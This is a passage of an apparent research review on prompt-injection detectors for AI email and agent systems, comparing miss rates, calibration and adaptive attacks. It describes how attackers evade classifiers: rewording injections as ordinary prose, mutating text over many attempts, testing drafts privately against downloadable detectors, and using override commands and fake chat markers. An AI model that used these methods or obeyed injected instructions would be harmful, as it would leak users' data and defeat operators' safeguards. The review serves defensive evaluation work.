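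The Qwen judge failed in a different way. Its AUROC on the same injections was 0.909, so it usually scored an attack higher than a clean document, but its frozen threshold was too high for this kind of text. It missed 80.5% of the attacks while flagging only about one clean document in a thousand. Biswas calls this purely a calibration failure, and an operator could catch more attacks by lowering the threshold.

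Biswas doesn't report the judge's miss rate at a reset threshold, so it is unclear how many more it would catch. AUROC covers every false-positive rate, including many that no office would accept, so a detector can have a good AUROC and still catch few attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ProtectAI v2 had an AUROC of 0.82 on AgentDojo but caught only 0.5% of the attacks at that rate. A judge built on the same Qwen model had an AUROC of 0.81 on BIPIA and caught 14.9%, even with its threshold set on the test's own harmless texts. That judge had a different prompt and was also tested on BIPIA's everyday tasks, so the result doesn't contradict Biswas's, but it gives reason to doubt that a new threshold would be enough.

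Kale and Vishwanath tested a simple text-only filter on applications that were new to it. When they kept the threshold from the training applications, the filter caught 38% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. It caught 87% when they reset the threshold using the new application's own harmless traffic. The same change lowered their activation probe's detection rate from 82% to 74%, so an operator can't assume that local calibration will improve detection. All of these attacks openly addressed the agent.

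### How confident the misses are

**Severity** is Biswas's name for the average of 1 − *p* over the missed attacks, where *p* is the detector's score. If four attacks score 0.95, 0.80, 0.40 and 0.10 and the threshold is 0.50, the detector misses the last two, and severity is (0.60 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.75. If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.35, the detector misses only the last one, and severity rises to 0.90. Severity can therefore get worse when the detector catches more attacks.

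Severity was about 0.99 or higher wherever Biswas reported it, but Biswas acknowledges that much of this result follows from the low thresholds. For the larger Prompt Guard 2, an attack counted as missed only if it scored below 0.004, so severity had to exceed 0.996. Biswas therefore also checked the average scores of the missed attacks, which were 0.001 to 0.007, two to thirty times lower than the thresholds.

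Sending uncertain cases to a human reviewer, a common remedy, would not catch these attacks. If an office reviews only texts that the detector scores between 0.2 and 0.8, for example, the reviewer would never see these attacks because their scores fall outside that range.

A related question is whether anyone can read the scores as probabilities. Of the texts that a well-calibrated detector scores at about 0.2, about 20% are attacks. To calculate **calibration error**, the evaluator sorts the texts into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with its actual share of attacks. With n_b texts in bin b and N texts in all, the pooled error is

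Σ (n_b / N) × |average score in b − share of attacks in b|.

Biswas also calculated the error over attacks alone. The correct score for every attack is 1, so this error equals one minus the attacks' average score. For the larger Prompt Guard 2 on harmful injections in documents, the pooled error was only 0.062, but the attack-only error was 0.907, which means that attacks scored 0.093 on average.

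Both figures come from the same scores, for 60 attacks and 778 clean documents. A useless detector that scored every text 0 would have no error on the clean documents and an error of 1 on each attack. Its pooled error would be 60 / 838, or about 0.072, so Prompt Guard 2's 0.062 is only slightly better. With 20 attacks in a million emails, the useless detector's pooled error would fall to 0.00002. Biswas proves that, in a set of N texts, m missed attacks with scores near 0 can add at most m / N to the pooled error, however dangerous they are. Averaged over the three classifiers and both kinds of injection in documents, the pooled error was 0.146 and the attack-only error was 0.915.

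The attack-only figure also has a weakness, because it measures how low the attacks score but not whether the scores are accurate probabilities. A detector that gave all 838 texts a score of 0.072, the true share of attacks, would be perfectly calibrated in the usual sense, yet its attack-only error would be 0.928. An office choosing between detectors will learn more by comparing their miss rates at a stated false-positive rate.

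Unlike those two rates, the share of alarms that are real depends on how rare attacks are. In *PIDS-Bench*, that share fell from 89% to 7% for the fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier when the number of harmless texts per attack rose from 9 to 999.

### Testing on datasets left out of training

A test that resembles the detector's training data can make the detector look better than it is, even with a carefully chosen threshold. Fomin avoided this with **leave-one-dataset-out testing**, training a probe on all but one dataset, testing it on the remaining one, and repeating this for each dataset. The pooled predictions gave the AUROC of 0.912 for Llama-3.1-8B, down from 0.996 in the usual test.

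The pooled figure hides large differences. On datasets it had not trained on, the probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool outputs, and 71.4% of the attack emails in LLMail-Inject, a collection from a public hacking contest (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025). It labelled 63.1% of BIPIA's texts correctly. A probe on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. The best threshold also varied between datasets, from 0.01 to 0.73.

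Fomin left all three of these datasets out of training at once. Average accuracy on them barely changed, from 62.3% to 61.6%, which suggests that training on one kind of indirect injection did little to help the probe recognise the others. A detector trained on last year's attacks is therefore likely to perform poorly when the format changes.

Outsiders usually can't retrain a released classifier, so they need to know what its developers trained it on. *Passing the Test You Trained On* searched PIGuard's published training data and found 1,116 texts from BIPIA. At a 1% false-positive rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of BIPIA's attacks but only 2.1% of AgentDojo's. For BIPIA, the study used only attack instructions that were absent from the training data, but they came from the same benchmark as the 1,116 texts and appeared in the same kinds of document.

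### Detection rates by product

Fomin also compared released products on indirect injections from BIPIA and LLMail-Inject. Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of them with a false-positive rate of 0.4%. LlamaGuard, Meta's classifier for harmful conversations, caught 27.4% at a false-positive rate of 3.0%. ProtectAI v2 caught 8.0% at 4.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B, prompted as a judge, caught 7.1% at 4.4%.

Fomin's own probe caught 66.7%, but it flagged 6.8% of harmless texts. Business emails from Enron account for more than 60% of those false alarms, so the overall rate understates how often the probe would flag harmless email. Which detector is better depends on how many false alarms the operator will tolerate. When Fomin raised the probe's threshold to match Prompt Guard 2's false-positive rate of 0.4%, the probe caught only 20.5%, less than Prompt Guard 2. At LlamaGuard's rate of 3.0%, it caught 60.4%,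 more than twice LlamaGuard's share.

A judge's results also depend on its prompt. Fomin tried four prompts with the same Llama model on a smaller sample. Detection ranged from 11%, with a 1.4% false-positive rate, to 93%, with an 18.9% false-positive rate. Fomin got the 93% result by telling the model to act as a security analyst, and the model then flagged 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless emails. With three worked examples in the prompt, the model caught 46% with a more usable false-positive rate of 3.5%.

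Larger judges can do far better than those with seven or eight billion parameters. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, inserted instructions into contracts to skew an AI system's review of them. At a 1% false-positive rate on public contracts, the larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 23.9% of the attacks and ProtectAI v2 caught 2.0%. Five simple text patterns caught 22.2% with no false alarms. The researchers then had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 screen the contracts and the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 check whatever Haiku flagged. Together the two models caught 90% of the attacks and flagged no clean contracts.

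ProtectAI v2 rarely flags ordinary business email, but it flagged 43% of the public contracts that Heimann and colleagues tested. In *MUZZLE* (2026), a study of attacks on web-browsing agents, it flagged more than 98% of harmless page content. A low false alarm rate doesn't guarantee useful detection. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) presents a detector that flagged 7 of the 339 harmless sentences in NotInject but caught only 2.33% of the attacks in one test set.

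Length is part of the problem. An operator usually splits a long document into pieces, or windows, and flags it if any piece scores above the threshold. If each of N windows has a false-positive rate p and the errors are independent, the rate for the whole document is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) calculates this for a 2,000-word document with 402 overlapping windows. If errors in different windows were independent, a 1% false alarm rate per window would become 98% for the document. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring windows share most of their words. But an evaluator who calibrates on short prompts and then screens long emails can still expect many more false alarms than planned.

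### Results closest to messages for people

None of these researchers set out to test messages addressed to people, but some of their results come closer to such a test than others. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught 69.4% of AgentDojo's attacks, which openly address the model, and 10.4% of BIPIA's, which generally don't. The payloads and host documents also differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the addressee alone. BIPIA's attacks that request unrelated everyday tasks were the hardest to catch. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA, caught 93% of them, while the next best detector caught 39% and the rest caught 20% or less.

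Heimann and colleagues varied the addressee on its own, though in single sentences rather than whole messages. They wrote 504 instructions about reviewing a contract. Half were addressed to "you", and the other half were identical except that they were addressed to any AI system reviewing the agreement. They also varied whether the sentence began with a command to ignore all previous instructions. The table gives the average change in score for six of the eleven classifiers. Horizon Labs and Wolf Defender are newer classifiers built to screen text from outside sources.

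| Classifier | Naming an AI system instead of "you" | Adding the override command |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | −0.065 | +0.900 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | +0.127 | +0.898 |
| ProtectAI v2 | +0.002 | +0.464 |
| PIGuard | −0.002 | +0.752 |
| Horizon Labs | +0.158 | +0.526 |
| Wolf Defender | −0.256 | +0.628 |

Naming an AI lowered the average score for seven of the eleven classifiers, although for two of the seven the change was 0.002 or less. Adding the override command had a much larger effect and raised the score of every classifier in the table, so an attacker facing these classifiers would gain far more by dropping the command than by dropping the mention of AI. This is evidence against the simple idea that classifiers miss messages to people because the messages don't mention an AI.

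This evidence is inconclusive because "you" could mean the model as easily as a person. A note to a named colleague, with a greeting and a reason for the request, might score differently. The figures are also changes in average score rather than miss rates, and the researchers ran this comparison without surrounding contract text.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) tested detectors on 50 generated business documents, 30 of which contained injections paraphrased to match the tone of the surrounding text. One detector with a previously perfect score caught none of the 30. Several detectors combined caught 22, or 73%, and flagged 10% of the harmless documents. With so few attacks, the true detection rate could be from about 54% to 88%. The combination caught all six attempts to extract data but only one of six attempts to obtain the system prompt. Employees don't have system prompts, so even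 attacks in a business tone may contain requests that make no sense to a person.

The most relevant figure for email comes from the LLMail-Inject contest, in which participants wrote emails to make a simulated assistant send a message without its user's permission. Many emails looked like ordinary correspondence, and one successful entry reads like a note from a friend who needs a favour at work. Abdelnabi and colleagues report recall of 60–68% for text classifiers whose thresholds were meant to keep false positives below 5%, and 99.4% for a language-model judge. The text classifier used in the contest was Microsoft's Prompt Shield.

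These rates cover every style of attack together, including undisguised commands to the assistant and imitation chat formatting, so the miss rate for emails that posed as correspondence could be higher or lower. Nearly all the attackers were also trying to get an email sent to a particular address, so the collection is less varied than its 208,095 distinct entries suggest.

The next table brings the main detection rates together. The last column states how close each result comes to measuring human-addressed injections.

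| Test | Detector | Attacks caught | False-positive rate | Closeness to human-addressed wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biswas, harmless-sounding injections | ProtectAI v2 | 31% | 40% | Partial: harmless content, but mostly requests no colleague would make |
| Same | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 31% | 15% | Partial, for the same reason |
| Same | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 3% | 3% | Partial, for the same reason |
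| Same | Qwen judge | 19.5% | 0.1% | Partial, for the same reason |
| Fomin, BIPIA and LLMail-Inject | Prompt Guard 2 | 37.3% | 0.4% | Mixed: some emails pose as correspondence, others command the assistant |
| Same | LlamaGuard | 27.4% | 3.0% | Mixed, as above |
| Same | Llama judge | 7.1% | 4.4% | Mixed, as above |
| Same | Activation probe | 66.7% | 6.8% | Mixed, as above |
| *Passing the Test You Trained On*, AgentDojo | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 1% | Distant: the attacks openly address the model |
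| Same study, BIPIA | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 1% | Partial: little open address to a model, but usually none to a person either |
| Heimann and colleagues, public contracts | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 23.9% | 1% | Partial: some attacks read like contract clauses, others like prompts |
| *Beyond Pattern Matching* | Several combined | 73% | 10% | Close in tone, but some requests suit only an AI |
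| Abdelnabi and colleagues, contest emails | Text classifiers | 60–68% | Below 5% | Closest for email, but mixed with openly AI-addressed attacks |

The attacks, harmless texts and thresholds differ between rows, so the rows don't form a ranking. A reported detection rate depends heavily on the test. For example, the larger Prompt Guard 2 caught from 10% to 69% of attacks at the same 1% false-positive rate.

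### Whether the missed attacks worked

To check whether the injections worked, Biswas tested them on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with no other defence. The 7B model carried out 41% of the 210 injections and the 3B model 43%. ProtectAI v2 missed 64% of the injections that worked on the 7B model and 68% of those that worked on the 3B model. The larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 60% and 53%, and the smaller Prompt Guard 2 missed nearly all of them. With ProtectAI v2 and the 7B model, about 26% of all the injections (0.41 × 0.64) therefore got past the classifier and worked.

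Biswas found no sign that the two larger classifiers were more likely to catch effective attacks. The models carried out 38–44% of the injections these classifiers missed and 37–46% of those they caught. But the uncertainty is large. For ProtectAI v2 and the larger model, the intervals were 31–46% for missed attacks and 34–58% for caught ones, so there could still be a real difference. Some of the injections the models carried out were also harmless. For example, both models followed every injected instruction to replace words with emoji, which wouldn't leak anything.

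Other detectors seem to miss mainly the weaker attacks. When Kale and Vishwanath tested their probe in new applications, four of the six agents had carried out a much smaller share of the attacks it missed than of those it caught. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, for example, had carried out 1% of the missed attacks and 25% of the caught ones. In the LLMail-Inject contest, the emails that the defences detected had triggered the assistant's email tool substantially more often than the undetected ones. PIShield had the opposite and more dangerous pattern, since it was better at catching attacks the model ignored than attacks the model carried out. Two detectors with the same miss rate can therefore let through very different amounts of harm, and an evaluator can measure the difference only by running the missed attacks on the assistant that the detector is meant to protect.

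## Tests in which attackers rewrite their messages

Most published miss rates come from fixed collections of attacks, whose writers could not see how the detector under test would respond. Real attackers often can see the response, so if a filter blocks an email, they can reword it and try again. An attack revised this way is an **adaptive attack**, and it can succeed far more often than a fixed one.

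*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore injections. The researchers then tested the model on 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. These attacks had succeeded 92% of the time on the older model but succeeded only 18% of the time on the new one. When the researchers developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself, the best one succeeded 94.6% of the time in a calendar scenario. The two tests used different tools, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but the researchers say they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the new attacks.

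*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem across the field. Researchers commonly test a new defence on known attacks that once worked against older models. Even when they search for new attacks automatically, they usually use a general-purpose method without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and bypassed all twelve they tested. The attack success rate was above 90% for most of the twelve, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. The study covers defences against jailbreaks as well as injections and measures whether the attack worked, so these figures are not classifier miss rates.

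Other studies from 2025 had similar results. Zhan, Fang and colleagues, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, bypassed eight defences with success rates consistently above 50%. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, AI coding assistants read the code of three defences, worked out their hidden prompts and assumptions, and wrote attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%.

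### Rewriting injections as ordinary prose

Biswas tested whether a simple automated attacker could get past two released classifiers. The test used 91 injections, 13 from each of seven categories. For each one, a language model wrote four paraphrases that kept the instruction but phrased it as ordinary document text. Biswas scored the paraphrases with each classifier and kept the one with the lowest score. The attacker needed only the classifier's scores, not access to its internal workings. Biswas then ran the chosen paraphrases on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to see whether they still worked.

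| | Prompt Guard 2 | ProtectAI v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate, original injections | 59.3% | 64.8% |
| Miss rate, rewritten injections | 98.9% | 86.8% |
| Carried out by the model, original | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Carried out by the model, rewritten | 15.4% | 19.8% |
| Both missed and carried out, rewritten | 15.4% | 16.5% |

After attackers rewrote their messages, Prompt Guard 2 caught one of 91 injections. But the target model also carried out far fewer of them, because the softer wording that lowered the classifier's score also made the model less likely to follow the instruction. Classifiers and models both recognise a blunt command easily. If an attacker rephrases it as a passing remark, the classifier may miss it, but the model may also treat it as part of the text to summarise.

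About one in six of the rewritten injections got past the classifier and also worked, which is the outcome that matters to the attacker. Some of the original injections already got through and worked, although Biswas presents the successful rewrites as working attacks that the rewriter manufactured. In the main study, which used the same seven categories in equal numbers and the same model, 29% of unmodified injections got past ProtectAI v2 and worked, and 23% did so with the larger Prompt Guard 2. An attacker who rewrote every message would therefore probably have done slightly worse than one who rewrote none, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Rewriting helps most when the classifier catches the original. Biswas doesn't say how many of the successful rewrites came from injections that the classifier had caught, which would show how much the attacker gained.

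The method may also overstate how much effectiveness attacks lose when they are reworded to evade the classifier. Biswas chose each paraphrase only for its low score, without checking which of the four the model was most likely to obey. An attacker who tested for both could pick one that scored just below the threshold and that the model was more likely to obey. Biswas considers the one-in-six figure a lower bound for a similar reason, since a better rewriter or more attempts would probably raise it.

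The sample is small, so the 95% intervals for the share of rewritten injections that got through and worked are wide, from about 9% to 23% for Prompt Guard 2 and 9% to 24% for ProtectAI v2. Of the 15 that got past ProtectAI v2 and worked, nine only made the model replace words with emoji. The scam category is more worrying, as eight of its 13 original injections worked. After rewriting, five got past Prompt Guard 2 and worked, and three got past ProtectAI v2 and worked.

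Qwen2.5-3B is also a small model, and a stronger one could be easier or harder to attack. Shi and colleagues found that models better at following instructions are sometimes easier to attack. But when Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attack emails based on techniques that had worked before, 18% succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 2% against GPT-5.2.

Biswas's rewriter aimed for ordinary document text rather than messages to a person, so the test measures the effect of harmless-sounding wording. Rewriting an injection to evade a classifier might weaken its effect on the model less if the new version is addressed to a person. A request to a colleague can be as direct as a command to a machine, so an attacker can change the addressee without softening the instruction. Aim's EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier and still controlled Copilot, but nobody has measured how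 often attackers can do both.

### A public contest with live defences

In the LLMail-Inject contest, human attackers took the role of Biswas's rewriter. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants submitted 461,640 emails in two phases. In each test, a simulated user asked an assistant to summarise recent emails or answer a question about a topic, and the assistant read the contestant's email along with several harmless ones. To win, the contestant had to make the assistant send a specified message to a specified address. At the fourth and last level, the message also had to include a profit forecast from another email.

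Contestants faced a language-model judge, Microsoft's Prompt Shield, the TaskTracker probe, or spotlighting, which marks the retrieved text and tells the model not to follow instructions in it. Some tests combined all four defences. The organisers explained how each defence worked and did not penalise failed attempts. After each submission, they told the contestant whether the assistant had retrieved the email, whether a defence had detected it, and whether the assistant had sent the right message. Contestants couldn't see the assistant's answer or its system prompt.

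The table compares the defences in the first phase. The success rates are for the fourth level with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, and the numbers of attempts are averages across all levels and both of the contest's models.

| Defence | Teams that eventually succeeded | Average attempts before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | 60% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 53% | Not reported |
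| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 |
| Language-model judge | 32% | 506 |
| All combined | 17% | Not reported |

Prompt Shield was the easiest to beat. Two of the winning teams reported that emails which got past the judge usually got past Prompt Shield too. The averages count only teams that succeeded, and results varied widely between teams, so the averages don't predict how long any one attacker would need.

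Some of the judge's advantage may come from a stricter setting. The organisers later ran the detectors on 1,000 business emails from Enron, with the contest's thresholds and prompts. Prompt Shield flagged none of them, the judge flagged 5%, and the combination flagged 10%. Prompt Shield might have caught more attacks if it had been set to allow more false alarms.

The contest also provides evidence of the trade-off between evading detection and getting the assistant to obey. In the first phase, the assistant used its email tool in response to about 19% of the emails that a defence detected (34,000 of 183,000), but only 4% of undetected emails (7,200 of 180,000). Part of this gap arose because some contestants sent harmless emails to see how a filter would react, and because the undetected group includes entries to levels that had spotlighting but no detector.

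In the second phase, the organisers blocked close paraphrases of earlier successful attacks, so contestants had to find new wording. They also updated Prompt Shield, and ran both versions on the emails from each phase that had made the assistant use its email tool. The older version's miss rate rose from 40% on the first-phase emails to 58% on the second-phase emails, and the newer version's rose from 32% to 51%. Since each version was the same for both sets of emails, the attacks must have become harder for Prompt Shield to detect. They didn't evade every kind of detector, as TaskTracker caught a larger share of attacks in the second phase than in the first, and the judge still caught 96.5%. Nobody succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in the second phase when all the defences were combined.

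### Contest emails that addressed a person

Abdelnabi and colleagues labeled emails addressed to people separately. They had a language model sort the emails that had not triggered the assistant's email tool into clear attacks, harmless messages and an "unclear" group. They told the model to label an email unclear if it seemed to address a person but might be meant to make the assistant act.

| | First phase | Second phase |
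|---|---|---|
| Clear attacks | 104,583 | 15,873 |
| Unclear, apparently addressed to a person | 23,911 | 13,796 |
| Harmless | 9,452 | 2,500 |
| Unclear as a share of the total | 17% | 43% |

The share of emails that seemed to address a person more than doubled, while Prompt Shield's miss rate rose by almost half or more. We would expect this if emails addressed to people are harder to detect, but it doesn't prove that they are. The organisers changed several other things between the phases, including removing the special markers that many earlier attackers had used to imitate a chat. The labels also cover only emails that failed to trigger the tool, while the miss rates cover only emails that triggered it.

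The organisers don't report a detection rate for the unclear group, but another researcher could calculate one from the labels and the result of every submission, which they have published. The rate would need careful interpretation, because some of the emails labelled unclear also ask the reader to summarise recent messages, which was the assistant's job in the contest. The attackers also chose their own payloads and wording, so the emails are not matched pairs.

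Contestants used many methods besides writing to a person. Damianakis and Psounis labelled a sample of 4,000 first-phase attack templates. About 76% imitated a trusted source through their formatting (compared with 35% in ordinary benchmarks), 69% disguised the text in some way (compared with 5%), and 67% used social engineering (compared with 29%). Social engineering here means giving a reason to comply, which an attacker can do with an AI as easily as with a person. The highest-ranked teams often inserted fake chat markers, which a colleague would not write in an email. The contest rewarded any attack that worked on the assistant, whether or not the email would convince a human recipient.

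### How detectors performed in Google's adaptive tests

Shi and colleagues tested eight defences, including four detectors, on Gemini 2.0. In the test scenario, the user asked Gemini to summarise a meeting invitation, and the attacker tried to make it copy the user's passport number into the calendar event. They developed the attacks with three automated methods. Actor Critic and TAP revise attacks written in natural language, while Beam Search adds strings of random tokens.

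The researchers ran each method twice. In the fixed version, they used it to develop attacks against Gemini with no defence, then switched the detector on. In the adaptive version, the detector was on while they developed the attacks. The table gives the success rate of each method's best attack, fixed first and adaptive second. An attack counts as successful only if Gemini carried it out and the detector missed it.

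| Detector | Actor Critic | Beam Search | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 65.4% → 75.0% | 97.8% → 68.0% | 99.8% → 62.4% |
| Self-reflection | 44.2% → 54.6% | 21.2% → 66.2% | 18.0% → 26.0% |
| Retrieved-data classifier | 68.2% → 5.0% | 0.4% → 14.8% | 37.6% → 10.8% |
| User-instruction classifier | 0.2% → 0.0% | 0.4% → 0.4% | 0.4% → 3.0% |

The perplexity filter flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability. With a threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless texts, the filter gave little protection because attacks in natural language contain no improbable strings. An injection written as a normal email would probably pass for the same reason. In the self-reflection defense, Gemini itself checks whether an attack has taken place. The best Beam Search attack succeeded three times as often against this defense once the search could adapt to it.

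The retrieved-data classifier is a separate model that reads the outside text and Gemini's response. Adapting to it made two of the three attack methods less successful. The researchers suspect that the detector gave the search little feedback about which changes were helping, although attacks that could beat it existed. An evaluator who ran only adaptive attacks would have reported a success rate of at most 14.8%, even though an attack developed without knowledge of the detector succeeded 68.2% of the time. Evaluators should therefore run both kinds of attack and report the higher success rate.

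This classifier also raised many false alarms. In earlier tests, it flagged 82% of harmless spam emails when protecting Gemini 1.5 Flash and 31% when protecting Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers had used a model trained to moderate harmful content, and they think it mistook spam for such content.

The user-instruction classifier did best. It only checks whether Gemini's action fits what the user asked for and never reads the outside text, so rewording the attack has little direct effect on it.

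### How attempts and access change a reported rate

Damianakis and Psounis calculate that about 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and a related 2024 contest, in which players tried to extract a secret from a system prompt, achieved their goal. Most submissions were failed drafts by people who kept trying, and 60% of the teams that attempted the fourth level against Prompt Shield with GPT-4o-mini eventually succeeded.

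If each attempt has an independent chance q of succeeding, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

With q at 2%, the result depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker can make.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |

Real attempts aren't independent. Attackers learn from failures, which raises their chances, but a team with a bad idea may keep failing in the same way. The calculation still shows why success rates per message and per attacker can't be compared directly.

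*Adaptive Adversaries*, a 2026 benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li, tests AI agents against repeated attempts by an AI attacker. The attacker reads the target's earlier responses and changes its approach, while the target treats each message as new. The attacker's first messages had a success rate of 0–1% across 21 scenarios, so a conventional test with one attempt per scenario would have made the agents look almost immune.

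Even crude changes can make an attack more successful if the attacker can try many of them. Shi and colleagues took an attack that worked on 4% of their validation prompts, then randomly changed its capital letters and removed vowels. After 100 rounds, keeping the best version each time, the attack worked on 32%. They estimated that more sophisticated searches could produce a highly successful attack on the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash for less than $10.

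The feedback an attacker gets matters as much as the number of attempts. Biswas's rewriter received each classifier's exact score, so it could identify the best of four paraphrases even if the classifier caught them all. The contestants learned only whether a defence had detected their email, which gave them less guidance per attempt. An outsider attacking a company may learn nothing unless the attack works. A useful report of an adaptive test therefore states how many attempts the attacker had, what feedback each one gave, and whether the success rate counts messages or attackers.

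An attacker may not need to make those attempts on the victim. Anyone can download Prompt Guard 2 or ProtectAI v2 and test drafts privately. Anyone with a Microsoft developer account can also test them on Prompt Shields, though its verdicts may differ from those of Copilot's classifier. A company that watches for repeated failed attacks may therefore see nothing unusual, because it receives only the finished email.

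## Detectors that use context, and limits on what a missed message can do

In Google's adaptive tests, the most successful detector checked only whether Gemini's action fitted the user's request, without reading the attacker's text. Other researchers have built detectors around similar comparisons. The approach should suit injections addressed to people, because an instruction to forward a contract doesn't fit a user's request for a summary, whether it is addressed to an employee or an assistant. No published test of these detectors varies the addressee, but some of the results provide indirect evidence.

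### Comparing the text with the task and the action

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that runs when an agent is about to act. Its inputs are the user's task, the text the agent has retrieved so far and the proposed action, such as sending an email.

The detector first narrows the retrieved text to the passages that seem to have influenced the action. It runs the task, text and action through a language model and records the attention weights that link the action to each token of the text. If aᵢ is the average weight for token i, the score of a ten-token window starting there is

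S(i) = (aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁ + … + aᵢ₊₉) / 10.

It keeps the highest-scoring window, with the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after it, and repeats this until it has three separate passages. This shortens even a very long email thread to about 630 tokens.

A second language model, the monitor, reads these passages together with the task, the action and a list of written rules. It gives a short reason and answers yes or no, so the operator has no threshold to set. Under the default rules, which operators can rewrite, a text contains an injection if it tries to divert the agent from the task, obtain secrets, move money or data, or add work the user didn't request. Instructions that the agent needs for the task don't count.

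On AgentDojo, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the detector cut the attack success rate from 22% to 1% or less. When there was no attack, the agent completed 71% of its tasks with the detector and 73% without it. When Meta's Prompt Guard replaced the detector, 13% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 40% of its tasks. The rules and the monitor seem to account for most of the detector's performance, since giving the monitor all the retrieved text produced almost the same result on AgentDojo. On a set of code-completion tasks, two automated methods that adapted their attacks to the detector succeeded 6% and 8% of the time, compared with 55% and 60% with no defence.

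Wang and colleagues measure false alarms only through lost tasks, so it is unclear how often the monitor would flag ordinary mail. In one mistake they print, a user had asked the agent to buy a pencil set, and the retrieved text included an email from someone called Alice asking the user to buy her a light bulb and giving her account details. The monitor called Alice's request an injection, although it was genuine and the agent hadn't acted on it. The monitor can therefore flag a request written to a person, but this one was harmless. The researchers concede that such cases are hard to judge without knowing whether the source is trustworthy.

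They didn't test human-addressed attacks. AgentDojo's attacks openly address the model, and the monitor's training examples were also direct instructions for a model, though written to avoid obvious attack phrases. Under one of the rules, if the user asks the agent to read an email from Alice, the monitor must treat instructions in that email as harmless. This prevents many false alarms, but it would also protect an attacker who had taken over Alice's account.

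Each check takes about eight seconds on a data-centre processor, so the researchers recommend running the detector only before risky actions. An operator might count sending, deleting and paying as risky. The detector would then not have run during the EchoLeak attack, because Copilot only had to write an answer that contained an image.

### Separating instructions that fit the task from those that conflict with it

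A tool's output can contain instructions that help with the user's task. A grammar checker, for example, may tell a writing assistant to shorten its sentences. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts text into three classes, of which only the first counts as an attack: text with an instruction that conflicts with the user's request, text with an instruction that fits the request, and text with no relevant instruction.

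Their detector also uses attention weights, but between the outside text and the user's request. For token i of the text and token j of the request, it collects the weights from every attention head in every layer into a list of numbers, zᵢⱼ. If the text has m tokens and the request has n, the simpler version averages these lists:

z̄ = (1 / mn) × Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ.

A small neural network converts the average into a probability for each class. The more accurate version processes each zᵢⱼ before averaging, which keeps more detail about individual token pairs. The method works because conflicting instructions tend to weaken the attention between the text and the request.

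The researchers had GPT-4o write tool outputs of all three kinds for 80 simulated agents. They trained the detector on eight agents from each of eight subject areas and tested it on the remaining two from each. Across three open models, the average miss rate was 2–5% and the average false-positive rate was 1–3%. Their breakdown by subject for one of these models has no error rate above 1%, which doesn't match the averages, so the exact figures are uncertain. Prompt Guard 2 had no false positives on the same tool outputs but missed 70–100% of the attacks, depending on the subject.

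The researchers also trained an ordinary text classifier on the same examples, but without the user's request. Surprisingly, it missed no attacks in five of the eight subject areas and at most 17% in the others, with false-positive rates of 3% or less. The attacks and harmless instructions must therefore have differed in wording, so the test is weak evidence of how well the detector would do when only the context separates them. In the printed examples, the harmless instructions read like advice to a shopper, while the attacks give the assistant a new task. If that pattern is common, a detector could have learned to treat text written for people as safe. Jia and colleagues didn't vary the addressee, so their results can't rule this out.

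False alarms rose on an outside benchmark. With Llama-3.1-8B, the simpler version flagged 15% of harmless texts and the more accurate one 6%. The researchers' adaptive attack on the simpler version raised the miss rate from zero to 5–8%, but the attack success rate without any defence fell from 41–49% to 17–20%. Biswas's rewriter showed a similar trade-off between evading the detector and controlling the model.

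Even a perfect detector of this kind would miss the attack on Comet's user, who had asked the browser to complete organisation tasks found in email, because the attacker's request to tidy the drive fitted that task. To catch it, a detector would also need to know whether the sender had any right to make the request.

### Following an attack through an email assistant

*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) breaks an attack into stages. The assistant has to retrieve the email, the email has to get past any defences, and the assistant has to call its email tool with the recipient and content the attacker wants. The researchers labelled these stages in the LLMail-Inject contest data and trained a small classifier for each stage that follows retrieval.

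Their detector combines these classifiers with a general text classifier, written rules for suspicious phrases, and checks that compare the email with the user's request. Those checks look for signs such as a new recipient or a request to send a message that the user never mentioned. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the separate signals, a logistic model combines them into one risk score:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)).

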